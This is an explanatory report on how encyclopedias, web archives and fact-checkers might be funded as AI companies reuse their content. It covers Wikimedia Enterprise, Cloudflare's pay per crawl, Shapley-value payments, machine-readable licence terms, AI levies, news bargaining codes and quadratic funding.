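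If the court agreed about retrieval, newspapers could demand a fee for it, but the foundation could not, because Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse the text commercially if they give credit and keep adaptations under the same licence. A win would bring Wikipedia more links and perhaps some donors and editors. The foundation loses little by conceding the point on training, since it could not charge for that either and it builds machine-learning tools itself. Its argument about copying would presumably also help web archives, which save pages in bulk without asking.

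### Contracts for bulk access

Companies can copy Wikipedia without permission, but some pay for better access. Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in October 2021, sells the data in three forms, according to its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Customers can request the latest version of a single article, download a whole language edition in a file that the service updates every hour, or receive changes as editors make them. The text is the same as on the website, so customers are paying for speed, volume and a contractual promise that the service will work.

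Wikimedia Enterprise customers also get data in a form that software can use directly. Scrapers often garble tables and references, so Enterprise supplies both separately, with scores for how badly an article needs sources and how unreliable its existing ones are. A developer that wants Wikipedia once, for training, can download it for free, but a search company needs new edits within minutes, day after day, to report events such as a minister's resignation.

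Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. It had 13 customers on its paid tier, including some on trial and some that contribute in kind, so a few large contracts probably raise the average of about $640,000. The service cost $4.4 million to run, including less than $500,000 for hosting. The profit of nearly $3.9 million repaid the losses of earlier years and equalled about 2 per cent of the foundation's spending. The foundation aimed to increase Enterprise's revenue by at least 10 per cent in 2025–26, to about $9.1 million.

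For Wikipedia's 25th birthday in January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as Enterprise partners for the first time, alongside Google and five smaller companies. It did not disclose prices. It had signed the agreements over the previous year, so some of the five may already be among the 13 customers and not represent new payments. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but the foundation lets customers stay anonymous.

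The foundation has limited how much it will earn this way. Under a policy from May 2025, commercial income may not exceed 30 per cent of its total income in any year. If *x* is commercial income and *D* is everything else, the limit is

x ≤ 0.3(x + D), which gives x ≤ (3/7)D

In 2024–25 *D* was just under $200 million, so *x* could have reached about $85 million. This is more than the $62 million that 30 per cent of that year's actual income gives, because extra commercial income also raises the total. The Wikimedia Foundation counts merchandise towards the 30 per cent as well, so Enterprise could have earned slightly less than $85 million, but still about ten times what it did earn.

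The cap could matter more if donations fell, because it drops by $3 for every $7 of donations lost. The foundation's own rules therefore prevent it from replacing its donors with AI companies. If its other income halved to $100 million, it could earn at most $43 million from companies, and the total of $143 million would cover about two thirds of its 2025–26 spending.

The rule is meant to keep the foundation independent. *Wikimedia Enterprise* (2021), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, cites the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as a warning because it depends on a single commercial partner for its funding. The analysis also points out that donors might give less if they saw large companies paying, just as government funding can crowd out donations.

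The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 suggests that the companies pay little for their use of Wikipedia. It estimates that 5 billion people get Wikipedia content, but only 1.5 billion read it on the foundation's own sites each month. The other 3.5 billion get it from search results, chatbots and elsewhere. In 2024–25, Enterprise earned about a quarter of a cent for each of them, while the foundation received 13 cents in donations for each reader on its sites. The 5 billion figure is little more than a guess at how many people use search engines, but even if only a billion people got Wikipedia content elsewhere, Enterprise would have earned less than a cent for each.

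The price is low partly because buyers can already take what the foundation is selling. Open Future reported in 2021 that the Enterprise team found it hard to impose further conditions on customers, and that the deals were likely to be half commerce and half corporate charity. The Wikimedia Foundation was more hopeful in the 2024–25 report, where it said that long-term contracts had reduced the burden of scraping and put it in a better position to ask for proper credit. Fees can pay for engineers, but credit matters because it can bring visitors who might become editors.

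### Does charging enclose the commons?

Hess and Ostrom described enclosure as a danger to a knowledge commons. Wikimedia Enterprise can look like an example, because volunteers wrote the articles for everyone, but companies that pay now get faster access and better-organised data than a student does.

The usual reply is that the foundation charges for infrastructure, such as heavy use of its servers, and leaves the knowledge free. If it didn't charge, donors would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. Open Future adds that a paid service could widen access, because Wikimedia's free tools were so hard to use that many small projects gave up. Wikimedia Enterprise also has a free tier and offers exceptional access for uses that fit the foundation's mission.

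The reply is mostly right, but customers paid nearly twice what the service cost, so some of the money was for more than infrastructure. The reply also holds only while the free route, which the foundation controls, remains practical. The foundation has to slow down abusive scrapers, as it already does. But if it slowed everyone until only paying companies could keep up with new edits, the legally free text would no longer be free in practice. A fair test is whether a university or a small company can still get a complete and current copy without paying.

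### Charging for each fetch

Most websites have no sales staff and no product like Enterprise. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20 per cent of websites, offers them a simpler way to charge AI companies. Since it handles requests before they reach a site's own server, it can stop a crawler that hasn't paid. It began testing this service, called pay per crawl, with selected customers in July 2025.

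Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site's owner sets one price per page for the whole site and decides whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. The company that runs a crawler registers with Cloudflare and publishes a public key, and the crawler signs every request with the matching private key. The signatures prevent anyone else from running up the company's bill or posing as a crawler that gets in free.

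When a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, Cloudflare replies with the price and code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for digital payments but sites have rarely used. If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, it receives the page with a note of the amount charged.

In its first request, a crawler can also include the maximum price it will pay. If that maximum is 1 cent and the site charges half a cent, the crawler gets the page and pays half a cent. If the site charges 2 cents, the crawler gets only a refusal and the price. Cloudflare adds up the successful requests, bills the AI company and passes the money to the site. Failed requests cost nothing, according to Cloudflare's *FAQs*.

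An owner can choose "charge" even for a crawler whose operator has no account with Cloudflare. Cloudflare then blocks the crawler but tells its operator that it could buy access.

Charging per fetch suits a host with overloaded servers better than one that needs money for new work. Cloudflare's *Error codes* gives a sample price of 1 cent. At that price, Full Fact would need about 180,000 paid fetches of one article to earn the nearly $1,800 that Facebook once paid it per check. An AI company might need only one fetch, since it can save the article and use it in thousands of answers. Full Fact could charge much more, but copyright doesn't protect facts, so the company could look for another site that reports the same finding.

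Charging would also change how companies crawl. PPC Land reported that more than half of the requests from crawlers Cloudflare regards as legitimate go to pages that have not changed since the last visit. A company that had to pay for each of those requests would presumably stop making most of them, which would reduce both the host's server costs and its income from the charge.

Cloudflare has not shown that pay per crawl earns much. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a review by Cloudflare staff from July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but give no earnings for pay per crawl. They say licensing still consists largely of individual deals and is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. In May 2026, Cloudflare was still "in discussions on AI pay per crawl" with one large customer, according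 to the transcript of its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Weiss and colleagues argue that blocking gave publishers the leverage to negotiate better deals. That is plausible, but Cloudflare sells blocking tools and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Google is the hardest company to charge, because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. A site that demanded payment from that crawler would risk losing its visits from Google, which supplies about 88 per cent of all referrals by Cloudflare's count. The British order of June 2026 lets publishers opt out of AI Overviews, but it does not require Google to pay publishers that remain in them.

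Cloudflare itself now considers fetches the wrong thing to charge for, because the number of fetches bears little relation to how often AI answers use a page. PPC Land describes two experiments that Cloudflare announced in July 2026. Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, will pay participating sites whenever their content appears in its results. You.com lets AI agents buy a single piece of premium content when they need it. Neither company disclosed its prices, and both are far smaller than Google.

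### Dividing the money from an answer

Peyronnet suggests paying the sources that appear in an answer according to their Shapley value, because equal payments would overpay those that added nothing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. Each source receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the sources could have been added.

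Suppose someone asks an AI system why a bridge closed and when it will reopen. A grader gives the answer 60 points out of 100 if the system reads only the encyclopedia article, 50 if it reads only the local newspaper, and 80 if it reads both. That is less than the sum of the separate scores because the two sources overlap.

| Order | Encyclopedia adds | Newspaper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia first | 60 | 20 |
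| Newspaper first | 30 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 35 |

If the company sets aside 0.8 cents for the answer, the encyclopedia gets 0.45 cents and the newspaper 0.35. The shares always add up to the whole amount, but the rule does not determine that amount, so the company and its sources still have to bargain over it.

Copies cause a worse problem. Suppose a newspaper's report alone would produce the 80-point answer, and nine other websites have rewritten it. Any one of the ten versions is enough to produce the answer, so each has a Shapley value of 8, and the newspaper that paid a reporter to phone the engineers gets a tenth of the money. AI makes rewriting almost free, so paying by Shapley value would encourage more of it unless someone could establish who published first.

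The shares also depend on what the model learned in training. If the system could score 70 on the bridge question without fetching anything, the two sources would add only 10 points between them. The system may have learned enough to score those 70 points from the same encyclopedia during training, and American courts may not require payment for that use. This would hurt encyclopedias more than newspapers, because much of an encyclopedia stays the same for years, while yesterday's news is too recent for any model to have learned in training.

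The calculation can also cost more than the payment. With two sources, the grader has to score four answers, including one that uses no sources. With ten it has to score 1,024, and with twenty more than a million. Researchers have found shortcuts. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), by Zikun Ye and Hema Yoganarasimhan, groups similar documents and values each group. *MaxShapley* (2025), by Sara Patel, Mingxun Zhou and Giulia Fanti, splits an answer into points and assumes that a set of sources is worth as much on each point as its best member, so nobody has to generate an answer for every combination. If the encyclopedia rates 6 on a point and the newspaper 10, they share the first 6 equally and the newspaper keeps the other 4, which gives the encyclopedia 3 and the newspaper 7.

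Even perfectly calculated payments would go only to the publishers of pages that the system fetched. An encyclopedia article may rely on a fact-check, and the fact-check on a dated copy in a web archive. If the system read only the encyclopedia, the fact-checker and the archive would get nothing, although the answer depended on their work. The AI company also holds the records of what its system fetched, so publishers couldn't check their payments without an independent auditor.

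### Licence terms that crawlers can read

The robots.txt file has no standard way to state a price or ask for credit, so Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds one. According to The Verge's *A pay-to-scrape AI licensing standard is now official*, Yahoo, Ziff Davis and the publisher O'Reilly Media backed the standard when the RSL Collective announced it. A site can use it to ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each fetch or a fee for each answer that uses a page. "Official" in the article's title means that the RSL Collective has finished the specification. AI companies don't have to follow it.

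Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote the licence Wikipedia uses, proposed a gentler version in June 2025. Its CC signals let the managers of a collection ask AI developers who use it for credit alone, or for credit plus a contribution to the collection, a contribution to the wider commons, or a commitment to keep the resulting AI system open. Contributions can be money or help in kind. Developers are supposed to decide in good faith how much to give, based on their use and their means, so CC signals work more like a request for donations than a set price.

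Whether such terms are binding depends on the law described above. If training is fair use, an American developer needs no licence for it, and the site's terms are only a request. In the European Union, a signal can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets owners reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining, and for material on the open web they must do so in machine-readable form. Peyronnet thinks enforceability is what is missing, since draft technical standards already exist.

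Sites can also enforce their terms by blocking crawlers that ignore them. Since August 2025, Cloudflare's customers have been able to put licensing instructions in the "Payment Required" message that a blocked crawler receives. This suits newspapers but does little for Wikipedia, whose text is already free for commercial reuse.

### What payment leaves unsolved

Publishers in Peyronnet's corpus-erosion model choose between staying open to crawlers and closing, and each design changes a different part of that choice:

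| Design | Effect on the publisher's choice |
|---|---|
| Bulk-access contract | Adds income that doesn't depend on visits, but rewards closing if the company will pay only for what it can't copy |
| Pay per crawl | Makes staying within reach of crawlers pay better |
| Payment by contribution | Does the same, in proportion to how much answers rely on the publisher |
| Machine-readable terms | Add a third option, access on stated conditions |

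In the model's worked example, if engines kept 80 per cent of a page's value, the best publisher would earn 0.2 by staying open and 0.3 by closing. Crawl payments worth 0.1 would be enough to keep it open. But paying every site the same price per page would also reward sites that generate millions of worthless pages, unless the AI company can judge quality and refuses to overpay. Peyronnet proposes a licence fee based on how much new content a publisher produces, because AI companies rely on a continuing supply of it. That would reward a newspaper or an encyclopedia, but not the work of keeping old records.

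Payment alone doesn't stop competing engines from taking too much, because an engine pays the same fee for a page whether or not it sends the reader there. An engine still gains users by answering more fully, while all the engines share the damage to the pages they depend on. If the fees pay for enough new content, the engines can take more without depleting the stock of pages, but competition then pushes them towards the new limit.

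A fee that depended on whether readers clicked through to the source would work better. An engine might owe 1 cent for each answer that didn't lead to a click and nothing for each one that did, so it would save money by sending readers to publishers. Publishers would need access to the engine's click records to enforce this. If only one engine agreed to the fee, it would bear a cost that its rivals avoided, so the engines would have to accept it together or a government would have to impose it.

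## Levies on AI and independent public funds

A government can make every AI company that sells in its market pay, which no single website can do. The usual tool is a levy, a compulsory charge whose proceeds go to a stated purpose. Like the property taxes that fund public libraries, a levy makes free riders contribute. Its designers have to choose which companies to charge, what quantity to apply the rate to (the base), who collects the money and who receives it. The choice of recipients matters most to encyclopedias and archives, because the money from existing levies on copying goes mainly to copyright holders.

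### The levy on private copying

Since the 1960s, many countries have let people copy music and broadcasts for their own use, first on tape and now on phones and computers. Because nobody could collect a fee from each person who copied at home, the law charges the companies that make or import the devices, usually a fixed sum per device based on surveys of how much people copy. The companies pay collecting societies, which manage rights for thousands of authors and divide the money among writers, composers, performers and producers.

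About 51 countries had private copying levies in 2026, up from 38 in 2017, according to the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. The levies raised €1.06 billion in 2024, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). Authors' societies received €379 million of that, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report*, and the rest went to other rights holders. CISAC estimates that the levies cost consumers between €1.14 a year per person for an elderly couple with few devices and €3.19 per person for a family of four with many. Its member societies get part of their income from the levies and so have an interest in low estimates, but even twice these amounts would be small.

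The levy has lagged behind prices and technology. It raised €1.046 billion in 2018, according to GEMA (2020), the German society for composers and songwriters, and the total rose by little more than 1 per cent over the next six years, while euro-area prices rose by about a fifth. A fixed sum per phone loses value every year unless somebody raises it. Lists of covered devices also go out of date. Japan's levy doesn't cover smartphones, and the American one, from 1992, covers only certain audio recorders. Four leaders of British collecting societies now want a device fund that would take 1 to 3 per cent of the sale price rather than a fixed sum, according to EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence* (2026). Supporters expect it to raise £250 million to £300 million a year, but the government wants more evidence first.

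More than 20 countries have laws that direct some of the money from copying levies to social and cultural purposes, such as artists' pensions, training and festivals. In France the share is a quarter. Legislators have therefore accepted that a copying levy can pay for things that benefit a whole field, regardless of whose work was copied, though so far only in the arts.

### A levy that would also pay for the commons

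Open Future, the European think tank that analysed Wikimedia Enterprise, wants an AI levy that would fund a much wider group of recipients. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposes charging commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators and rights holders, but also to public broadcasters, museums and libraries, open platforms and publicly run AI systems.

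In Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons*, Keller argues that copyright payments would miss most of the people and institutions whose work trained AI models, because developers used the whole open web, including out-of-copyright books, government data and Wikipedia. Tracing each work's contribution to a model would also cost more than most works are worth. Keller proposes funding the institutions that everyone relies on and charging companies when they sell AI services, since by then there is revenue to measure. Researchers and developers of open models would owe nothing for training, and publishers could still sell licences for retrieval.

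Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) proposes a levy on the revenue of AI systems and of any other service built on a model trained on publicly available material. Nearly all large models were trained on such material, so a regulator would not need a list of each model's training data. In *The idiot's case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, Pearce (2026) also favors a tax for its simplicity, because it avoids disputes about which crawlers to block, how to grade scraped data and whether fair use covers retrieval.

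The proposal mixes two reasons for paying. If the levy is compensation, companies can reply that American courts have so far found training on lawfully acquired books to be fair use, and that Wikipedia's licence lets them reuse its text for free. If it is a tax to fund a public good, nobody has to prove that AI companies owe anything, but it is less obvious why they in particular should pay. The best reason is probably that they reduce visits and donations to websites. That would justify a charge on services that replace visits to websites, but not on a program that sorts invoices, even if its model learned from the web.

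### What one per cent would raise

Keller leaves the rate open, but the sums involved are large. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year.) One per cent of that is $1 billion a year, nearly five times the Wikimedia Foundation's income. It would cover all of the following:

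| Expense | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| All spending of the Wikimedia Foundation, 2025–26 | $208.5 million |
| All spending of the Internet Archive, 2025 | $27.8 million |
| Meta's average payments to fact-checkers, 2016–2021 | about $19 million |
| The last full federal grant for American public broadcasting | $535 million |
| Total | about $790 million |

No single government could collect the whole $1 billion, because it can normally charge only for sales in its own market. If a fifth of the revenue came from customers in the European Union, a 1 per cent levy there would raise $200 million from the two companies, roughly enough to run Wikipedia and its sister projects. Applying the levy to Google, Microsoft and others would raise more.

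The levy as Open Future words it could also apply to the same money twice. Suppose a company sells a legal assistant for $100 a month and pays OpenAI $40 of that to use its model. If each pays 1 per cent of its revenue, the levy on the $100 subscription comes to $1.40. A company that built its own model would pay $1. Letting firms deduct payments on which the levy had already been charged would remove the difference.

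A levy set as a percentage of revenue grows with the industry, unlike a fixed sum per phone. But the cost of an archive does not double when chatbot sales do, so a permanent rate would eventually raise far more money than the Samuelson condition justifies, or far less after a slump. Lawmakers could instead set the fund's budget every few years and adjust the rate to raise that amount.

### Where governments stand

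The German government made the most detailed official proposal of 2026 in its reply to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The reply is unpublished, but the news agency dpa reported its contents in late November. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scheme in which AI providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video in the EU that competes with human work. Collecting societies would pass the money to rights holders, but only to those who let AI companies train on their work for free. Rights holders who refused could still negotiate licences individually.

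The charge falls on output because training is hard to challenge in court. An author who sues usually has to show that the model reproduces the work, and judges may apply the law of the country where the training happened. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig pointed to GEMA's lawsuit against the music generator Suno, in which a Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. A charge on generating content in the EU would apply wherever the company had trained the model, even if nobody could recognise a particular work in the output.

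Little of this money would reach the institutions this report covers. Wikipedia's volunteers own the copyright in what they write, but few belong to a collecting society, and the Internet Archive doesn't own the pages it saves. A fact-checker who writes articles might qualify for a share as an author. Cornelißen notes that the collecting societies had suggested similar schemes earlier and would deduct their costs from the new income.

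On 17 November, Germany and ten other countries urged the Commission to propose new copyright law for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Three days later, 14 countries supported Germany's initiative. Their agreement that legislation is needed doesn't commit them to the German levy. The Commission plans to propose a package that touches on copyright in the second quarter of 2027, and Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it.

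The European Parliament has become more cautious about a levy on AI companies. In a July 2025 draft report, the German member Axel Voss suggested a flat interim fee of 5 to 7 per cent of their global revenue, which would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic at their July 2026 revenue rate. Open Future objected that it was unclear whose revenue counted or from which activities. The report that Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026 is not binding. According to Şimşek, it calls for an assessment of payment for past uses and for voluntary collective licences.

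A statutory licence resembles a levy. The law lets every developer use protected works at a price set by a regulator, so authors cannot refuse and developers do not have to find each one. A study for the European Parliament (2025) favoured this over private licensing, on the grounds that private licensing would involve high negotiating costs and too many refusals. In a December 2025 working paper, India's industry department proposed a version that links payments to developers' revenue. Only registered rights holders would receive money, and Keller criticises the paper for leaving out the rest of the commons.

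Josef Drexl, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues in the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* that authors should be paid whether or not a model trained on their work. He reasons that AI articles compete with journalists even when they copy nothing. Each collecting society would divide its AI money among authors in proportion to what it had paid them over the previous five years. Authors would not have to prove that a model had used their work, but a Wikipedia editor with no earlier payments would get nothing.

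Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has proposed a levy on the revenue of all commercial AI providers in Europe, including foreign ones, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. He says Europe's opt-out rules are unworkable and put European developers at a disadvantage. A levy that also applied to American and Chinese rivals would presumably cost Mistral less than the present uncertainty does.

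### News bargaining codes

Australia and Canada tried another kind of compulsion, with laws that make platforms negotiate with news publishers but don't set the price. Under Australia's 2021 code, if negotiations failed, an arbitrator could choose one side's final offer. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, the government softened the law, and Google and Facebook then signed private deals. The government never had to formally apply the code to either company. In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals.

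Canada's Online News Act of 2023 applied to platforms that showed links to news. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, and so owed nothing. Google kept showing news links and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Because the law charged for something a company could stop doing, a platform could avoid the charge by dropping news. For example, a platform that earned $30 million from news links but had to pay $50 million for them would save $20 million by removing them.

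Australia plans a levy on Google and Meta that falls if they strike deals with news publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *Australia to tax Meta if it doesn't pay news publishers*). In an invented example, a platform owes $60 million and may deduct $1.50 for every dollar it pays publishers, so $40 million in deals would cancel the levy and save it $20 million. In August 2026 the government raised the levy and based it on advertising revenue alone, according to iTnews' *Australia hikes levy for tech giants* (2026). Removing news links would not reduce that revenue much, so Meta could not avoid paying that way, as it did in Canada.

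*Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* (Park, 2026) reports that the Australian scheme still leaves out AI platforms and that critics say it favours large outlets over small independent newsrooms. A bargaining code rewards organisations that have something to withhold, but Wikipedia can't threaten to withdraw its text, and few people outside journalism and research would immediately notice if an archive closed. Law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba writes for the Knight First Amendment Institute that there is no guarantee publishers will spend the money on reporting. The Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times both cut their newsrooms despite having very rich owners.

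An AI levy could repeat Canada's mistake if it charged for each news page a system fetched, because the company could fetch fewer pages and rely on what the model had already learned. The company could not avoid a charge on the whole service's revenue this way.

### Why the source of public money matters

Bloch-Wehba would prefer a public foundation that funds journalism directly, and thinks it should avoid the fate of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Congress created the corporation in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations, about 1,500 by the end. It received $535 million a year, which Congress approved two years in advance so that a change of mood in Congress would not affect the stations immediately. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. The corporation began to close within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in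 January 2026.

An earmarked tax is harder to cut than a yearly grant because it continues until somebody repeals it, whereas the grant stops unless somebody renews it. The end of the corporation shows the limits of this advantage. Its money was already approved, so its opponents had to pass a law to cancel it. They did so by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate, using a special procedure that avoided the 60 votes most bills need there. An earmark might have protected the stations from neglect, but a determined majority could still have repealed it.

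A levy also creates opponents that a grant from the general budget does not. No single industry paid for public broadcasting, so none stood to gain much from ending it. AI companies would save the entire cost of a levy if it were repealed, and they could afford to lobby for repeal every year.

Finland funded compensation for private copying with a levy on makers and importers of devices until the end of 2014. From January 2015 the money came from the state budget, as Alén-Savikko (2015) describes in *New system for compensating private copying*. The budget provided €11 million until 2025, when the government halved the amount to €5.5 million. Kopiosto's *compensation for private copying* reports that the collecting society's fund for films and other audiovisual work had to reduce its support drastically that year, and that payments to individuals fell from 2026.

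The cut may not have been arbitrary. The number of Finns who made private copies had halved since 2015, according to Finland's Ministry of Education and Culture's *Survey* (2023), so a levy tied to the surveys might also have shrunk. It would probably have shrunk in steps, since CISAC recommends that countries review their rates every two to four years. Paraguay, by contrast, halved its levy on imported devices all at once in 2024, then reversed the change in 2025 after rights holders objected.

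Germany's broadcasting fee has stronger protection. Every household pays it, and an independent commission calculates how much the broadcasters need. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt, one of the 16 states, blocked an increase of 86 cents a month. The constitutional court put the increase into effect in 2021 because the constitution protects the broadcasters' funding. In most countries, an AI levy earmarked for archives by an ordinary law would not have this constitutional protection.

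### Public funds for digital commons

Some governments already pay for shared digital resources without a levy. In 2022, Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, to maintain free software that companies and public offices depend on but seldom pay for. It contracts the software's maintainers to do specified work, such as fixing security flaws or writing tests. In 2023, it committed €1 million to GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers.

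Contracts like these suit the software behind an archive or encyclopedia better than its contents, because an agency can check whether a programmer has repaired a crawler without judging whether any article is true. But the German agency's money comes from the federal budget, and in its first years it had less than €20 million a year for all its work.

In December 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands launched a consortium for digital commons, using a legal form that lets EU countries run joint digital projects. Like a town that taxed itself to fund Wikipedia, a country that pays alone has little reason to count the benefits to its neighbours. Sharing the cost eases this problem because the group takes more of those benefits into account. An EU levy could fund such a body, though no current proposal connects the two. Keller thinks a worldwide effort would be best but considers a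 regional one more realistic.

### Who would bear the cost

Companies can pass a levy on to customers, and Cornelißen expects them to. The German government has warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available. A 1 per cent levy would have a small effect, adding at most 20 cents a month to a $20 subscription, while Voss's upper rate of 7 per cent would add about $1.50. If users pay, the levy becomes a tax on people who use AI answers, which is reasonable because many of them also benefit from the encyclopedia behind those answers. The burden is heavier on firms with thin margins. A company that keeps 2 cents of each dollar as profit would lose half of that profit to a 1 per cent levy on revenue if it could not raise prices.

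Avoidance is a bigger problem. Google doesn't charge for AI Overviews, so the revenue from them is part of what it earns from advertisements on the search page. Microsoft can include an AI assistant in the price of its office software and say that the assistant accounts for a tenth of the price or a hundredth. A regulator would need a rule for dividing such income, and any rule would favour someone. Australia doesn't need such a rule because it charges all advertising revenue, but that includes revenue from services that have nothing to do with news. Companies that run a downloaded open model for their own staff would owe nothing, because they have no AI sales.

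Foreign governments may retaliate against a levy. Most of the largest AI companies are American, and President Trump has treated taxes on digital services as discrimination against American firms. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before the first payments were due. The EU sells the United States about $600 billion of goods a year, so an extra tariff of 0.1 per cent would come to $600 million, three times what the levy in the earlier example would raise, though American buyers would bear part of that. Such threats do not always succeed, and France and Britain have kept their digital services taxes for years. A levy that also charged European companies such as Mistral would be easier to defend than one with thresholds that only American firms reach.

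Fact-checkers worry about political control, because a government that distributes the money can favour friendly institutions or frighten the others into caution without cutting anything. For journalism, Drexl proposes a citizens' levy, modelled on the broadcasting fee, in which voters decide each year which publishers receive the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of its costs on paying journalists, which would discourage it from replacing them with AI. Ministers could not then cut a newspaper's funding to punish it for a hostile story. But voters would choose names they know, so a web archive would probably do as badly with them as it does with donors.

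## Matching funds, assurance contracts and pay for past results

A government or foundation with money for archives and fact-checkers can choose recipients by what people will pay for, or by what a project has already achieved, instead of leaving the choice to officials or a popular vote. Economists have designed methods for each. Many of the largest trials have taken place around Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose developers depend on free software and had money to experiment with.

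### Quadratic funding

Ordinary matching funds multiply gifts by a fixed ratio. New York City, for instance, matches small gifts to candidates for city office eight to one. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, argue that sponsors often set such ratios arbitrarily. Their alternative, quadratic funding, pays a project

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each *c* is one person's gift. A hundred gifts of $1 yield $10,000, because the hundred square roots add up to 100. One gift of $100 yields only $100. A matching fund pays the difference between *F* and the gifts, which is $9,900 for the small gifts and nothing for the large one.

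Suppose three people give $1, $4 and $9. The square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the project receives 6 squared, or $36. At the margin, another dollar from each person would add about $6, $3 and $2 respectively to that total. If they stop at these amounts, they must value a further dollar for the project at a sixth, a third and a half of a dollar. These values add up to $1, the cost of that dollar, so the project has reached the size that the Samuelson condition requires.

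The formula also gives the reader in the first section, who had no selfish reason to support a $2,000 archive, a reason to contribute. If a thousand readers each give a fifth of a cent, the formula awards the archive $2,000. Each gift adds about $4 to the award, which is worth about 0.6 cents to a reader who values the whole archive at $3, more than the gift itself. But the readers have supplied only $2 and the matching fund $1,998. Quadratic funding is therefore a way of deciding how to spend money that somebody else still has to raise.

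The proof assumes an unlimited matching fund and donors who think only of their own benefit, act independently and ignore any tax that pays for the match. If money is short, the sponsor can pay the same fraction of every match, which in theory leaves all projects underfunded to about the same degree. Gitcoin, a grants platform for free software, adopted the formula in 2019. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found that Gitcoin used up its matching money early in each round. After that, a new gift mostly moved matching money from one project to another.

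### One donor with a hundred accounts

A $100 gift from one account earns no match, but if the donor splits it evenly among a hundred accounts, it earns $9,900. A donor who owns the project keeps that match as profit. Even if the sponsor paid only a tenth of each match, the donor would get back $1,090 for the $100.

A hundred real people could do the same by agreeing to fund a sham project and share the proceeds. Buterin and colleagues think such groups would tend to break up. In their example, each member contributes $1,000 and makes a profit of $9,000, but a member who secretly contributes nothing makes $9,801. This incentive to cheat is little protection if the organiser can see who has paid.

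Gitcoin had both problems. Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* describes open attempts at bribery and many gifts that clearly came from one source in that 2020 round, which distributed $175,000 of matching money. By the fourteenth round, in 2022, fraud was a much larger problem. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, its checks flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors as probable fakes and kept $879,000, a quarter of the matching money, from being misallocated. Many of these people gave from several accounts because they hoped the projects would later hand out free digital tokens to donors, not because they wanted to steal the match.

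The checks probably also flagged at least 6,000 genuine donors, since Gitcoin estimated from a sample examined by human reviewers that only about 9,900 accounts were fake. To save money, it had cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which left its software with less to learn from.

### Popularity and the single-cause donor

In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove that even honest donors cause quadratic funding to overspend when they also give out of concern for one another. If a project helps one person who has a thousand loyal friends, the friends' small gifts can draw matching funds away from a project that helps two people. Six of the eight volunteer managers they interviewed said that Gitcoin's rounds favoured the most popular projects, and one complained that some teams were better at marketing than at building.

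The original formula squares the sum of the square roots of the donations, which gives every pair of donations, *a* and *b*, a match of 2√(ab). A hundred $1 donors form 4,950 pairs, which earn $2 each. The revised formula designed for Gitcoin pairs groups instead of individuals. Gitcoin treats the donors to each project as a group, so donors with different giving histories earn a project more than donors who always support the same things. Managers chose the revised formula or a blend of the two in 32 of 38 rounds. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Weyl helped to invent both formulas, so an outside evaluation would be welcome.

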